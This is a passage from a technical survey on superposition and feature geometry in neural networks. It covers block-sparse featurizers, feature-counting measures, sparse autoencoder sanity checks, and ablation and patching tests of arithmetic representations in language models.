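NDM also has a resolution limit, because its parts started at 32 dimensions in GPT-2 and 64 or more in the larger models, and merging can only make them bigger. So a two-dimensional block such as the circle of days would be hidden inside a larger part. Huang and Hahn expect finer divisions to be possible with more computing power. They list the assumption of strict orthogonality as another possible reason some parts were hard to interpret.

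### Block-sparse featurizers

ISA and NDM divide the dimensions of a layer among the blocks, which therefore cannot have more dimensions in total than the layer. But blocks might themselves be in superposition. *Structuring Sparsity* allows for this with block-sparse featurizers, which resemble sparse autoencoders except that each dictionary entry is a small subspace. The model is

h = Σ D_g z_g + noise,

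where the sum covers the active blocks, the q columns of D_g span block g, and z_g gives the position within it. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and that each block is active with probability π, with its position then uniform in a ball of volume V. The most probable explanation of h minimises

½‖h − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln[(1 − π)V/π].

The penalty applies to activating a block, but not to moving around inside it. Rotating a block's axes changes nothing, so its individual columns have no meaning on their own. The length of the vector D_g z_g shows how strongly the block is active, and the vector's direction shows which variant of the concept is present.

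Finding the best set of active blocks is computationally hard in general, so the paper trains three approximate versions. The vanilla version computes all z_g with one linear map and keeps the k longest. The Grassmannian version does the same but requires perpendicular columns within each block and uses the same weights to encode and decode. The group lasso version shortens every z_g by a learned amount and drops those that reach zero. No version applies a ReLU to individual coordinates, because nonnegative coordinates would cover only a sector of the subspace.

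The researchers tested recovery on artificial activations of width 128. Each activation was a sum of four shapes, drawn from 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes such as circles, spheres and tori. Together the shapes need about 240 dimensions, so no set of orthogonal blocks could hold them all. A single block recovered a shape's contribution with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the version of the method, against an achievable maximum of about 0.99. A sparse autoencoder reached only 0.53, even using the best-fitting entries for each shape. The data were built to match the assumptions of block sparsity, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

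### How large are the blocks?

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error cannot determine the block size. *Structuring Sparsity* instead counts the bits needed to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. The total includes the list of active blocks, the coordinates within those blocks, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Blocks save bits mainly by shortening the list. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits, while naming 48 active directions out of 24,576 takes 497, although both provide 48 coordinates.

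On activations from DINOv3, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla version did so with blocks of one to three, so single directions sometimes did as well as blocks. Description length changed little near these minima, and the paper draws conclusions only from the general direction of the effect.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also trained featurizers with 16-dimensional blocks and found an average stable rank of about 3. They conclude that most concepts in the model have two to four dimensions, but that estimate depends on the measure. For the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, the effective rank of the same blocks was roughly 10, or about 60–66% of the 16 available dimensions. A typical block thus has a few strong directions and many weaker ones, and the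 results do not show whether the weaker ones belong to the concept.

In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, earlier researchers had found individual neurons that respond to curves within a narrow range of angles. A single block covered all angles. As a curve makes one full rotation, the block's activation traces a loop with components that go around once, twice and three times, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. The two-turn component explains why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. In a simulated circle with added noise, the two-turn and three-turn components each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance, so they are unlikely to be artefacts in the block.

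The researchers rendered twelve objects under a moving sun and looked for blocks in DINOv3 that followed the lighting. One block followed the measured brightness and another followed the amount of shadow for all twelve objects. Single blocks also detected image classes better than single sparse-autoencoder entries, but this comparison used labels to choose the best direction within each block, which isn't possible for one-dimensional entries. The researchers suspect that block sparsity would be the wrong assumption for language and video, and Fel and colleagues likewise expect other domains to need other methods.

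### Grouping features by co-occurrence

A third approach starts from a trained sparse autoencoder and groups entries that are active in the same texts. Li, Michaud and colleagues did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) for about 16,000 entries from Gemma-2-2b. They recorded which entries were active together within 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents, and clustered the entries without using their directions. Their best measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. With two clusters, one covered mathematics and code, and the other covered ordinary English. Adding a third cluster mainly split the English one into short messages and scientific papers.

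They then clustered the entries again by the cosine similarity of their directions. The two sets of clusters agreed more than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier could also predict an entry's co-occurrence cluster from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These results rule out chance, but they don't show that the match is close, because even weak agreement can produce such numbers when there are thousands of entries. Some agreement is also likely by construction, because entries with similar directions tend to respond to similar activations. Each of the two clusters contains about 8,000 directions, so neither has to lie in a small subspace, and they are not blocks in the sense used for ISA or NDM.

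*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses co-occurrence to look for smaller groups. A sparse autoencoder can represent a curved shape with a few entries that are active everywhere on it, or "tile" it with many entries that each cover a small region. The first kind are active together and the second kind mostly exclude each other, so the method has to look for both. It fits an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which assigns each pattern s of active and inactive entries the probability

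P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

After allowing for all the other entries, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two entries tend to occur together and negative if they tend not to. On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the strong couplings, positive or negative, grouped the entries by shape. In a language model, the method found shapes that the researchers already knew from labelled data, as well as new ones. The paper concludes that similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues used for grouping, is not always enough.

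### Recovering the triangle and the heptagon

ISA solves the triangle-and-heptagon example because the triangle feature and the day are chosen independently. The variance is already equal in every direction, so no rescaling is needed. The two true planes are the only perpendicular pair with zero mutual information, because neither plane can be split into independent parts. The shortcut through ICA also works if ICA places its axes in the planes. Two axes in the same plane then share at least 0.92 bits of mutual information for the triangle or 1.95 bits for the heptagon, while axes in different planes share none.

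Without noise, NDM has nothing to minimise, because the 21 points repeat and all nearest-neighbour distances are zero at every rotation. Adding a little noise around each point solves this. If a plane has p equally common clusters, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is proportional to √p, because more clusters leave fewer samples in each. The true planes have three and seven clusters, for a total of √3 + √7 ≈ 4.4. After a typical wrong rotation, both planes have all 21, for a total of 2√21 ≈ 9.2. NDM should therefore find the true planes if gradient descent gets close enough. This relies on the blocks being orthogonal and on exclusive features leaving only a few points in each block.

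Comparing each point with only a few others also helps. Among three random candidates, the chance of an exact match is 70% in the triangle plane and 37% in the heptagon plane, but 14% in a plane that shows all 21 points. This may be why NDM worked best with very few candidates in the toy tests, a result Huang and Hahn could not explain. Once NDM has found the planes, they expect a sparse autoencoder with one active entry per part to find the cluster centres, which here are the three triangle directions and the seven days.

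A block-sparse featurizer would probably fail, because both planes are active on every input. Two blocks that span any two complementary planes reconstruct the data perfectly, so the objective doesn't favour the true planes. With eleven blocks, the objective favours a wrong solution. Any two of the 21 points lie in a plane through the origin, so eleven planes can cover all the points with one active block per input instead of two. The objective would favour the true planes if each were active on only 10% of inputs, independently. Each input would then need 0.2 active blocks on average, and adding eleven blocks for inputs where both planes are active would lower this only to 0.19.

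Grouping features by co-occurrence requires a dictionary that already contains the ten features. The phi coefficient is −1/2 between triangle features, −1/6 between days, and 0 between a triangle feature and a day. Grouping features with high positive values would therefore separate the members of each plane, while grouping those with strong relationships of either sign would put them together correctly. In real text, the result would also depend on the window used to count co-occurrences. Monday and Tuesday can't both be the day of a single event, but they often appear within the same 256 tokens.

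### Does the arrangement of features carry extra information?

Finding the plane that contains the days of the week doesn't explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition doesn't account for this kind of structure. In its thought experiment, someone rebuilds a layer from a list of its features and when each is active, using any set of nearly perpendicular directions. The rebuilt layer would lack the order of the days, which a later layer might need. Specifying the exact directions would restore the order without explaining it. The essay predicts that such structure is common, because two-dimensional maps of dictionary features show rich patterns and circles may just be the easiest shapes to notice.

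One reply is that correlations between features explain the arrangement. Apollo Research anticipates it but doubts that a large correlation matrix counts as understanding. For 100 million features, the matrix would cover about 5 × 10¹⁵ distinct pairs. Later work strengthened the reply by replacing the matrix with simple rules. Karkada and colleagues derived their circle from little more than the distance between months, and constructive interference explains why a narrow network would copy such correlations. On this account, superposition produces clusters and ordered circles when features are correlated, so the patterns in feature maps are not evidence against it.

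But correlations alone don't determine the arrangement. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, the circle of months disappeared in wide layers even though the data stayed the same.

The triangle-and-heptagon example also distinguishes the two accounts. Swapping the vectors for Tuesday and Friday does not change the correlations between features, any R² or the two planes. But a later layer that adds two days by rotating the plane through two-sevenths of a turn would now give wrong answers. Neither the list of features nor their correlations therefore contain the order of the days. A correlation-based account could still explain how a network learned the order, but only from the correlations between days and other words.

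## Can a layer be shown to hold more features than dimensions?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues asked whether a statistical test could detect superposition, and left the question open. Researchers can easily count the features in a toy model because they choose the features and can read their directions from the weights. In a trained network, they first have to estimate the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, so the count depends on the autoencoder as well as the layer.

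### Counting with known directions

When the directions are known, the toy-model measure Dᵢ, or feature dimensionality, gives each feature's share of a dimension. Shi and colleagues note that Scherlis and colleagues called the same quantity "capacity". The values add up to at most the rank of W, so the number of features in a layer cannot be determined from their total. The average is more informative. It is 0.4 in the triangle-and-heptagon example, where ten features share four dimensions.

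Dᵢ can be misleading when a direction is very short. If three features have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.000001), Dᵢ is 1 for all three, although the third has almost no effect on the activations. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, therefore recommends checking |wᵢ|² as well. Bal's example, a tiny direction that overlaps two others, scores 1 only because the paper's formula omits a normalisation. With the normalisation in the original formula, it scores about 2 × 10⁻¹².

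The same check helps with low values. Bal trained a toy model with 160 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was inactive on 99% of inputs. The network kept all 160 features and spread them almost evenly, although each scored only about 0.08, low enough to suggest that it had been dropped. The features' squared lengths averaged 1.4, and restoring the normalisation raises the score to about 0.11, close to the 0.125 that each feature would get from an equal split of the 20 dimensions.

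Features in an incompletely trained model can also appear to be in superposition. In a model with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where no features need to overlap, 82% of the features counted as being in superposition under Bal's classification after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension.

Dᵢ depends only on the directions, so it doesn't show whether any decoder can recover the features. Shi and colleagues define a packing degree that takes recovery into account. It is the largest number of features that meet both conditions for superposition, divided by the width. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions. With a strict tolerance, the triangle-and-heptagon example has a packing degree of 10/4 = 2.5 if any decoder is allowed, but only 3/4 with affine decoders, because they can't recover the days within that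 tolerance.

### A test for sparsity

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt to test trained networks in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They fitted a dictionary of unit-length columns with non-negative coefficients, using the same kind of loss as a sparse autoencoder. They divided the average sum of the coefficients by the average largest coefficient. If every input has five active features of equal strength, the result is 5. Their preferred version adds a penalty for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

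On synthetic data, both versions were close to the true number of active features up to about 20, then levelled off. They also separated three sparse data sets from three that were not sparse sums of directions. Token embeddings from several small language models scored much lower than Gaussian noise, as expected if they are sparse. In four BERT models, the first and last layers were the sparsest.

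However, a layer can be sparse without superposition. For example, 100 perpendicular features in 100 neurons would pass the test if few were active at once. The test may also fail when superposition is extreme, because Deng and colleagues warn that sparse sums start to look Gaussian when features far outnumber dimensions.

The number of active features also depends on the dictionary. In the triangle-and-heptagon example, giving each of the 21 combinations its own column lowers the sum of the coefficients from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41. Given enough columns, the fit therefore uses the combination columns, and the test result is one active feature instead of two.

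### An entropy-based count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed counting features directly. They train a sparse autoencoder and record how strongly each dictionary entry activates over many inputs. Entry i's share of the total activation is pᵢ, and the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F has the same formula as effective rank, with activation shares in place of variance shares. If all entries have equal shares, F is the number of entries. With four entries and shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, F is 3.4. Dividing F by the width m gives ψ, the number of effective features per neuron.

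Bereska and colleagues define superposition as ψ > 1. They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem concerns how many bits it takes to identify a symbol, not how many neurons it takes to carry features. F is easier to defend as the number of equally used entries that would have the same entropy.

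F gives little weight to rare features, even though these are the ones superposition can store most easily. If a layer of width 100 has 100 common features with 90% of the total activation and 10,000 rare ones that share the rest, F is only 219. That is 2.2 features per neuron, when the actual number is 101.

To validate the measure F, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity from 0.1% to 99.9%. They fitted a 40-entry autoencoder to each model's activations. The resulting values of F had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the models' weights. An older measure based on squared weights failed this test, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where 1 to 4 was expected. The correlation is good evidence that F rises and falls with superposition in small models, but it does not show that the scale of F is right. The reference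 values were also not based on the number of features a decoder could recover.

### What the count showed

If superposition requires sparse features, it should be absent from tasks that use most of their features on every input. Bereska and colleagues tested this with Tracr, a tool that compiles readable programs into transformer weights. A program that reverses a sequence had 45 dimensions but only 12 effective features, so ψ, the ratio of effective features to dimensions, was about 0.3. As they compressed the layer, ψ rose to 1 and stayed there. Further compression reduced the number of effective features, F, along with the width, and then performance collapsed. A sorting program with 10 effective features behaved the same way.

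Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced F by up to 50%, with the largest effect in narrow networks. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network stores copies of each feature in several neurons, so the feature survives when some are switched off, and that this leaves room for fewer features. If they are right, dropout increases polysemanticity while reducing superposition.

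They also followed a network as it learned addition modulo 53. Such networks often show grokking, a sudden jump in performance on unseen examples long after they have memorised the training data. F dropped sharply at the jump, as one would expect if the network had replaced many memorised cases with a compact rule.

Training on deliberately perturbed inputs raised F by up to 100% on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. This contradicts the toy-model paper's prediction that such training would always reduce superposition.

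In the language model Pythia-70M, the count was highest for feed-forward layers and lowest for attention layers. The paper gives two conflicting figures for feed-forward layer 1. One is about 10,000 effective features, or 20 per neuron. The other is 5,600 out of 21,000 dictionary entries that activated, which would be about 11 per neuron.

Most of these results compare networks measured in the same way, as Bereska and colleagues recommend. The claim that a layer has more features than dimensions instead depends on the absolute value of ψ.

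### How the dictionary affects the count

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so a useful feature count F should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small parity tasks, using dictionaries with 32 to 1,024 entries. F levelled off when the sparsity penalty was at least 0.1, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. At 0.01, F kept growing. Even when F levels off, the value it reaches depends on the penalty.

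The growth at weak penalties comes from feature splitting, in which several entries replace one. For example, an entry for legal text might become separate entries for contracts, statutes and court rulings in a larger dictionary. It is often unclear whether the new entries correspond to finer features or divide one feature arbitrarily.

The triangle-and-heptagon example shows how far apart the answers can be. Each of these dictionaries reconstructs every activation vector exactly:

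| Dictionary | F | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, one for each plane | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ten entries, one for each feature | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 21 entries, one for each combination | 21 | 5.25 |

In the first row, each block's activation is the length of its vector. An analyst could report anything from no superposition to more than five features per dimension without making a calculation error.

Curved features can raise the feature count F without limit. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs points on a circle using one active entry per input. Seven evenly spaced columns leave about 6% of the squared length unexplained, and 70 columns leave less than 0.1%. F rises from 7 to 70, but the circle still lies in a plane and may represent a single angle.

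Signed features alone can raise ψ above 1. A ReLU encoder cannot produce negative entries, so a feature such as distance north or south of the equator needs one entry for each sign. A layer with m perpendicular features of this kind, all equally strong and symmetric around zero, can have F = 2m and ψ = 2. Gaussian noise fits the same description, so data with no features can also have ψ = 2.

### Does the dictionary contain the right features?

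A count of dictionary entries would be more convincing if the entries matched the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested for this match on synthetic activations with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active on each input. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

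When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if a column had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality could not be used to tell which type had recovered more features.

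The entropy-based count uses only activation shares, so it wouldn't reveal this either. A dictionary with 3,200 equally used entries gives F = 3,200 even if it contains only three of the true features.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations more accurately while recovering fewer of the underlying features. Bal fitted TopK autoencoders to a toy model that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. With four active entries per input, the autoencoders recovered all 22 features. With 13, they recovered only 11% of them, although the reconstruction error was 34 times smaller.

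Bal counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with some column was at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. But a matching column does not always activate when its feature is present. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matching columns never did, and in a poorly trained one, 17 didn't. Part of the reason is that two features can have opposite directions, w and −w. A single column then matches both and is counted twice, but it activates for only one of them.

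Bal looked for 83 concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small and found matching columns for seven. One of the seven columns did not respond to its concept, though with so few matches the failure rate is very uncertain. A few columns were also the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each dictionary entry and use the description to predict where the entry would activate. In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every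 time it appeared, accuracy fell to about chance.

Most entries in the random copies responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas entries in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. This difference, which the average score did not capture, is some evidence that the trained models' entries reflect learned computation.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks produce such good results. The input may already be sparse, with random layers preserving that sparsity, and random layers may also create sparse structure themselves. In a small experiment, they passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, and the output was almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely as the output from sparse data.

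A random network can also meet the definition of superposition. Pythia-70M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width of 512. Random embeddings give each token its own direction. These directions overlap only slightly, and each position holds one token, so a decoder can recover the token's identity. The embedding layer therefore holds nearly 100 recoverable features per dimension before any training. It is easy to show that a layer has more features than dimensions if token identities count as features, but much harder to show that training added such features.

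Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 entries on Gemma-2-2B and kept every column within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones; 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single entry; and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. When the random columns were completely fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and editing scores were clearly lower.

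The restriction still left the columns plenty of room to learn. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature direction perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The experiment shows that good scores do not require accurate feature directions, but it doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing.

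### When can the directions be identified?

Overlapping directions are not impossible to identify in principle. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, studied functions of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ·x),

where each vᵢ is a hidden direction and σᵢ is an unknown response to it. The analyst can choose any input x and observe f(x) with a small error. Liu proved that an efficient algorithm can find every direction with a non-linear response, up to its sign, even when there are more directions than dimensions. No two directions may be nearly parallel.

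Linear responses have to be excluded because their individual directions can't be recovered from the output. If f(x) = v₁·x + v₂·x, the output depends only on the sum v₁ + v₂, and many other pairs have the same sum. The Fourier transform of a non-linear response σ(v·x) is concentrated on the line through the origin along v. The transform of a sum of such responses therefore has one line for each direction, and the algorithm searches for these lines.

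The theorem also requires the responses to have bounded slope, which rules out squared responses. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane give Σ(vᵢ·x)² = (3/2)|x|² however they are rotated, so squared responses would not reveal their directions.

This result does not solve the problem for recorded activations. An analyst with only a sample of activation vectors cannot choose inputs and observe a function's outputs, and Liu notes strong evidence that even simpler versions of the problem are computationally hard without that choice. Feeding chosen vectors into the next layer would come closer to the theorem's setting, but for a single ReLU layer the hidden directions are the neurons' input weights, which the analyst can already read.

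Identifying features from recorded activations alone depends on assumptions about them, such as how many are active at once. These assumptions can favour the wrong answer, as the 21 combinations show.

### Comparing two networks

If two networks store the same features along different overlapping directions, their activations should look less alike than their features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated the size of this effect for uncorrelated features. For two networks with direction matrices W₁ and W₂, let G₁ = W₁ᵀW₁ and G₂ = W₂ᵀW₂. Two standard similarity measures then both approach

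tr(G₁G₂) / √[tr(G₁²) tr(G₂²)].

If d features are stored in random directions in m dimensions, and m is much smaller than d, the score is about m/d. Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions would score only about 0.09. Two networks with wider layers could score higher even if they share only some of their features.

This suggests an indirect test, which is to extract the features with sparse autoencoders and see whether the similarity rises. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tried it on pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They first matched individual neurons one to one, then matched the autoencoders' dictionary entries instead. In toy models with 64 features, this change raised the similarity score sharply at widths of 16 and 32 but lowered it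 at width 8. In two image classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, the score rose in three of the four layers tested and fell in a middle layer of ResNet50.

One-to-one matching is weak evidence for superposition, because a rotation also lowers the score for neurons. If one network were a rotated version of another, their neurons would match poorly even if each network's features were perpendicular. An autoencoder could improve the match by undoing the rotation.

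Linear regression avoids this problem because it can undo a rotation. Longon and colleagues found that dictionary entries from one network generally predicted a second network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Dictionary entries also improved predictions of activity in the human visual cortex, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. They used randomly initialised autoencoders to control for the larger number of predictors. However, one network's entries usually predicted the other's entries less well than neurons predicted neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect that errors from the two autoencoders add up, and they acknowledge that an autoencoder might improve alignment by constructing new representations.

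Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement for most pairs of layers from the vision models DINO and CLIP. But they trained the autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's entries. The entries also had twice as many dimensions as the activations. Both choices favour the dictionary entries, whether or not the models use superposition.

### What would a convincing demonstration require?

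To show convincingly that a layer with m dimensions holds more than m features, researchers would need to list more than m labelled features and describe a single decoder before the analysis. The decoder would then have to recover every listed feature on new inputs to a stated tolerance. If the features are uncorrelated and their R² values sum to more than m, the layer holds more than any affine decoder could recover.

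Besides that total, the analyst has to show that each feature adds its own direction to the activation vector, because a non-linear decoder can also compute properties that the layer does not store separately, such as the XORs of stored bits. One way is to estimate the directions from some combinations of features and use them to predict the activations for unseen combinations. The XORs would fail this test because their estimated directions would be close to zero.

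The analyst would also have to rule out a description with fewer features. For the days of the week, this means testing inputs that fall between two days or mention two days at once. Running the same analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the network would show how many of the features were recoverable before training. If the features come from a dictionary, their count should stay stable across dictionary sizes, sparsity penalties and training runs, and clearly exceed the count from random columns.

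Networks trained on known features come closest to meeting these conditions. Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia autoencoder of width 800 had 5.7 words in superposition per dimension, though at a lenient threshold of R² = 0.5. The Pythia-70M count falls well short because it has no labelled features to check against and relies on a single set of pretrained dictionaries. The main obstacle for language models is getting thousands of labelled features that are defined independently of the dictionary.

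## Does the model use the structure that was found?

A complete list of a layer's features would not show which ones affect the model's output, because a network can encode a property that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers change the activations and measure the effect. The results can still mislead, for example when the intervention changes the output through directions that the network does not normally use.

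### Four claims about arithmetic

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, separated four claims that a high probe score tends to blur together:

- Decodability: the activations differ between the values of a concept.
- Shape: they form a particular curve, such as a circle or a helix.
- Ownership: the shape belongs to this concept rather than to a related one.
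- Causal use: the model's output depends on the shape.

They tested all four on two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B). They recorded activations at five layers, at the equals sign that ends the prompt, and kept only the problems the model answered correctly. Their 108 concepts include digits, carries and partial products. They ran each analysis on the original activations and on two preprocessed versions. This gives 4,860 "cells", each a combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing.

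The running example is the units digit of 23 × 17 = 391, which is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. The digit can also be decoded from a model that encodes only the partial product 21, so a successful probe for the digit does not show that the model represents it separately.

### Decodability and overlap

For each concept, Kumar and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of all problems that share a value. The units digit of the answer has ten such averages, or centroids. They stacked the centroids as rows of a matrix, with row v equal to

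√(Nᵥ/N) (μᵥ − μ),

where μᵥ is the centroid of value v, Nᵥ is its number of problems, N is the total number of problems, and μ is the overall average. The SVD of this matrix finds the directions that best separate the values. They kept the leading directions whose singular values exceeded the 99th percentile from 1,000 shuffles of the labels. These directions span the "probe subspace", and a cell counts as decodable if at least one direction survives.

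Without preprocessing, 1,445 of 1,620 cells (89%) were decodable. Of the other 175, 155 had too few problems per value to test, so only 20 failed the shuffle test. With thousands of problems, even a small difference between centroids can exceed what chance would produce. Unlike the probe scores in earlier sections, the shuffle test's result does not depend on accuracy on new data.

They then checked whether the probe subspaces of different concepts overlap. Their measure was the smallest principal angle, which is the smallest angle that any vector in one subspace makes with any vector in the other:

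θ = arccos(largest singular value of BᵀB′),

where the columns of B and B′ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. A pair counted as overlapping if θ was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for random subspaces of the same dimensions. Depending on the model and task, this was true of 78–91% of pairs.

Kumar and colleagues call such pairs superposed, but the overlap doesn't establish superposition. One shared direction is enough to pass the test, and many of the concepts are functions of the same digits, so their centroids would share directions even in a layer where every digit had its own perpendicular subspace.

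### Comparing shapes

The next stage fits curves to the coordinates z = Bᵀ(h − μ) inside the probe subspace. Each candidate shape is a list of functions φ(v) of the concept's value. A circle with period 10 uses cos(2πv/10) and sin(2πv/10), which puts 9 next to 0. A torus combines two circles with different periods. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value. It uses a cosine, a sine, the value itself, and the products of the value with the cosine and the sine. The model for every shape is

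z = Wᵀφ(v) + noise,

where the unknown weights W rotate, stretch and possibly flatten the shape.

For each shape, Kumar and colleagues averaged the likelihood over all possible W, weighted by a Gaussian prior, because choosing the best W would favour shapes with more functions. This average is the shape's evidence, which rises with a better fit but falls with unnecessary flexibility. They selected a shape if its log evidence was at least 5 nats higher (odds of about 150 to 1) than that of a cubic curve with no periodic part.

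A single exact shape won clearly in 338 cells, always a ribbon or a torus. Earlier work had found numbers on a helix in these three models, and the simple helix is a special case of a ribbon. For the clear wins among the study's twelve core concepts, the median lead over the cubic was 10,866 nats, so the evidence for periodic structure is strong. The evidence for the exact shape is weaker because the comparison covers only seven candidates, none of which lets the ten digits take arbitrary positions.

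### Removing related concepts

To test ownership, the researchers listed the related concepts for each target before running any experiments. For the units digit of a product, the list includes both operands, their units digits, the units partial product and the carry. They combined the probe subspaces of these concepts into one orthonormal basis R, removed it from every activation,

h − μ → (I − RRᵀ)(h − μ),

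and fitted the shape again. If the shape's lead over the cubic grew, they called it owned. Otherwise they called it inherited. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19%) were owned and 81% were inherited.

This rule makes ownership hard to establish. A shape counts as inherited if the removal shrinks its lead over the cubic at all, even if it still clearly beats the cubic, or if the removal leaves it unchanged. In the triangle-and-heptagon example, suppose an analyst lists the triangle features as related to the days. Removing the triangle plane does not affect the heptagon, so the heptagon would count as inherited, although it belongs to the days by construction. No cell in the study had exactly zero change, but a rule based on whether the shape survives the removal could give a very different percentage.

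The verdict for the units digit largely follows from arithmetic. Products that end in 1 have units partial products of 1, 21 or 81, so their centroid is a weighted average of the centroids for those three values. Removing the partial product's subspace therefore removes nearly everything that separates the digits. This would happen even if the model stored the units digit along its own direction, because that direction would also appear in the partial product's centroids. The digit's shape was inherited in all 30 cells that received a verdict.

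At layer 20 of GPT-J, removing the subspaces of the two tens digits in an addition problem eliminated 70% of the variance in the coordinates of the tens column sum (the sum of those two digits), yet the ribbon's lead rose from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. If each digit only added its own vector to the activations, almost nothing would have remained. The surviving ribbon therefore suggests that the layer encodes the digits in combination.

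The verdicts also depend on the lists of related concepts, which exist for only 46 of the 108 concepts. If a list omits a related concept, a shape inherited from that concept can appear to belong to the one being tested. The removal is also linear, so traces of a related concept outside its probe subspace can remain.

### Ablation and patching

The last stage changes the activations at the equals sign and measures the effect on the answer. If the columns of P are an orthonormal basis of the subspace under test, the two interventions are

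ablation: h → h − PPᵀ(h − h̄)

patching: h → h + PPᵀ(h′ − h).

Ablation replaces the part of h inside the subspace with its average over problems. Patching replaces it with the corresponding part of h′, the activation vector from another problem. For 23 × 17 = 391, ablation removes the information that the final digit is 1, and patching inserts the final digit of a different answer.

Any disturbance might harm the model, so the researchers repeated each intervention on five random subspaces of the same dimension. They measured the effect on the answer's logit, the raw score that the model gives a token, and subtracted the average effect of these controls. They counted a cell as causally active if ablating the shape's directions still changed the logit by at least 0.5 after this subtraction. The controls match the number of directions but not the size of the disturbance, because five random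 directions in a space of 4,096 hold only about 0.1% of the variance on average, and the shape's directions can hold far more.

For the units digit of the answer, the four tests gave these results:

| Test | GPT-J | Llama | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | yes | yes | yes |
| Best shape, without preprocessing | ribbon | ribbon | torus |
| Ownership | inherited | inherited | inherited |
| Effect of ablation beyond controls, in logits | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.82 |

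Across the 1,330 cells, ablating the whole probe subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Ablating only the shape's directions (at most five) lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This share ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J.

The effects were largest in the middle layers. At layer 14 of GPT-J, ablating the probe subspaces of the core addition concepts lowered accuracy by 53 points on average. Across all layers, 179 of the 180 core cells were decodable, but at layer 4 the average effect of ablation stayed within two points of zero for every model and task. This may be because later attention layers can still retrieve the digits from earlier tokens. The study intervened at only one position, so a small effect does not rule out that the model uses the concept at other positions.

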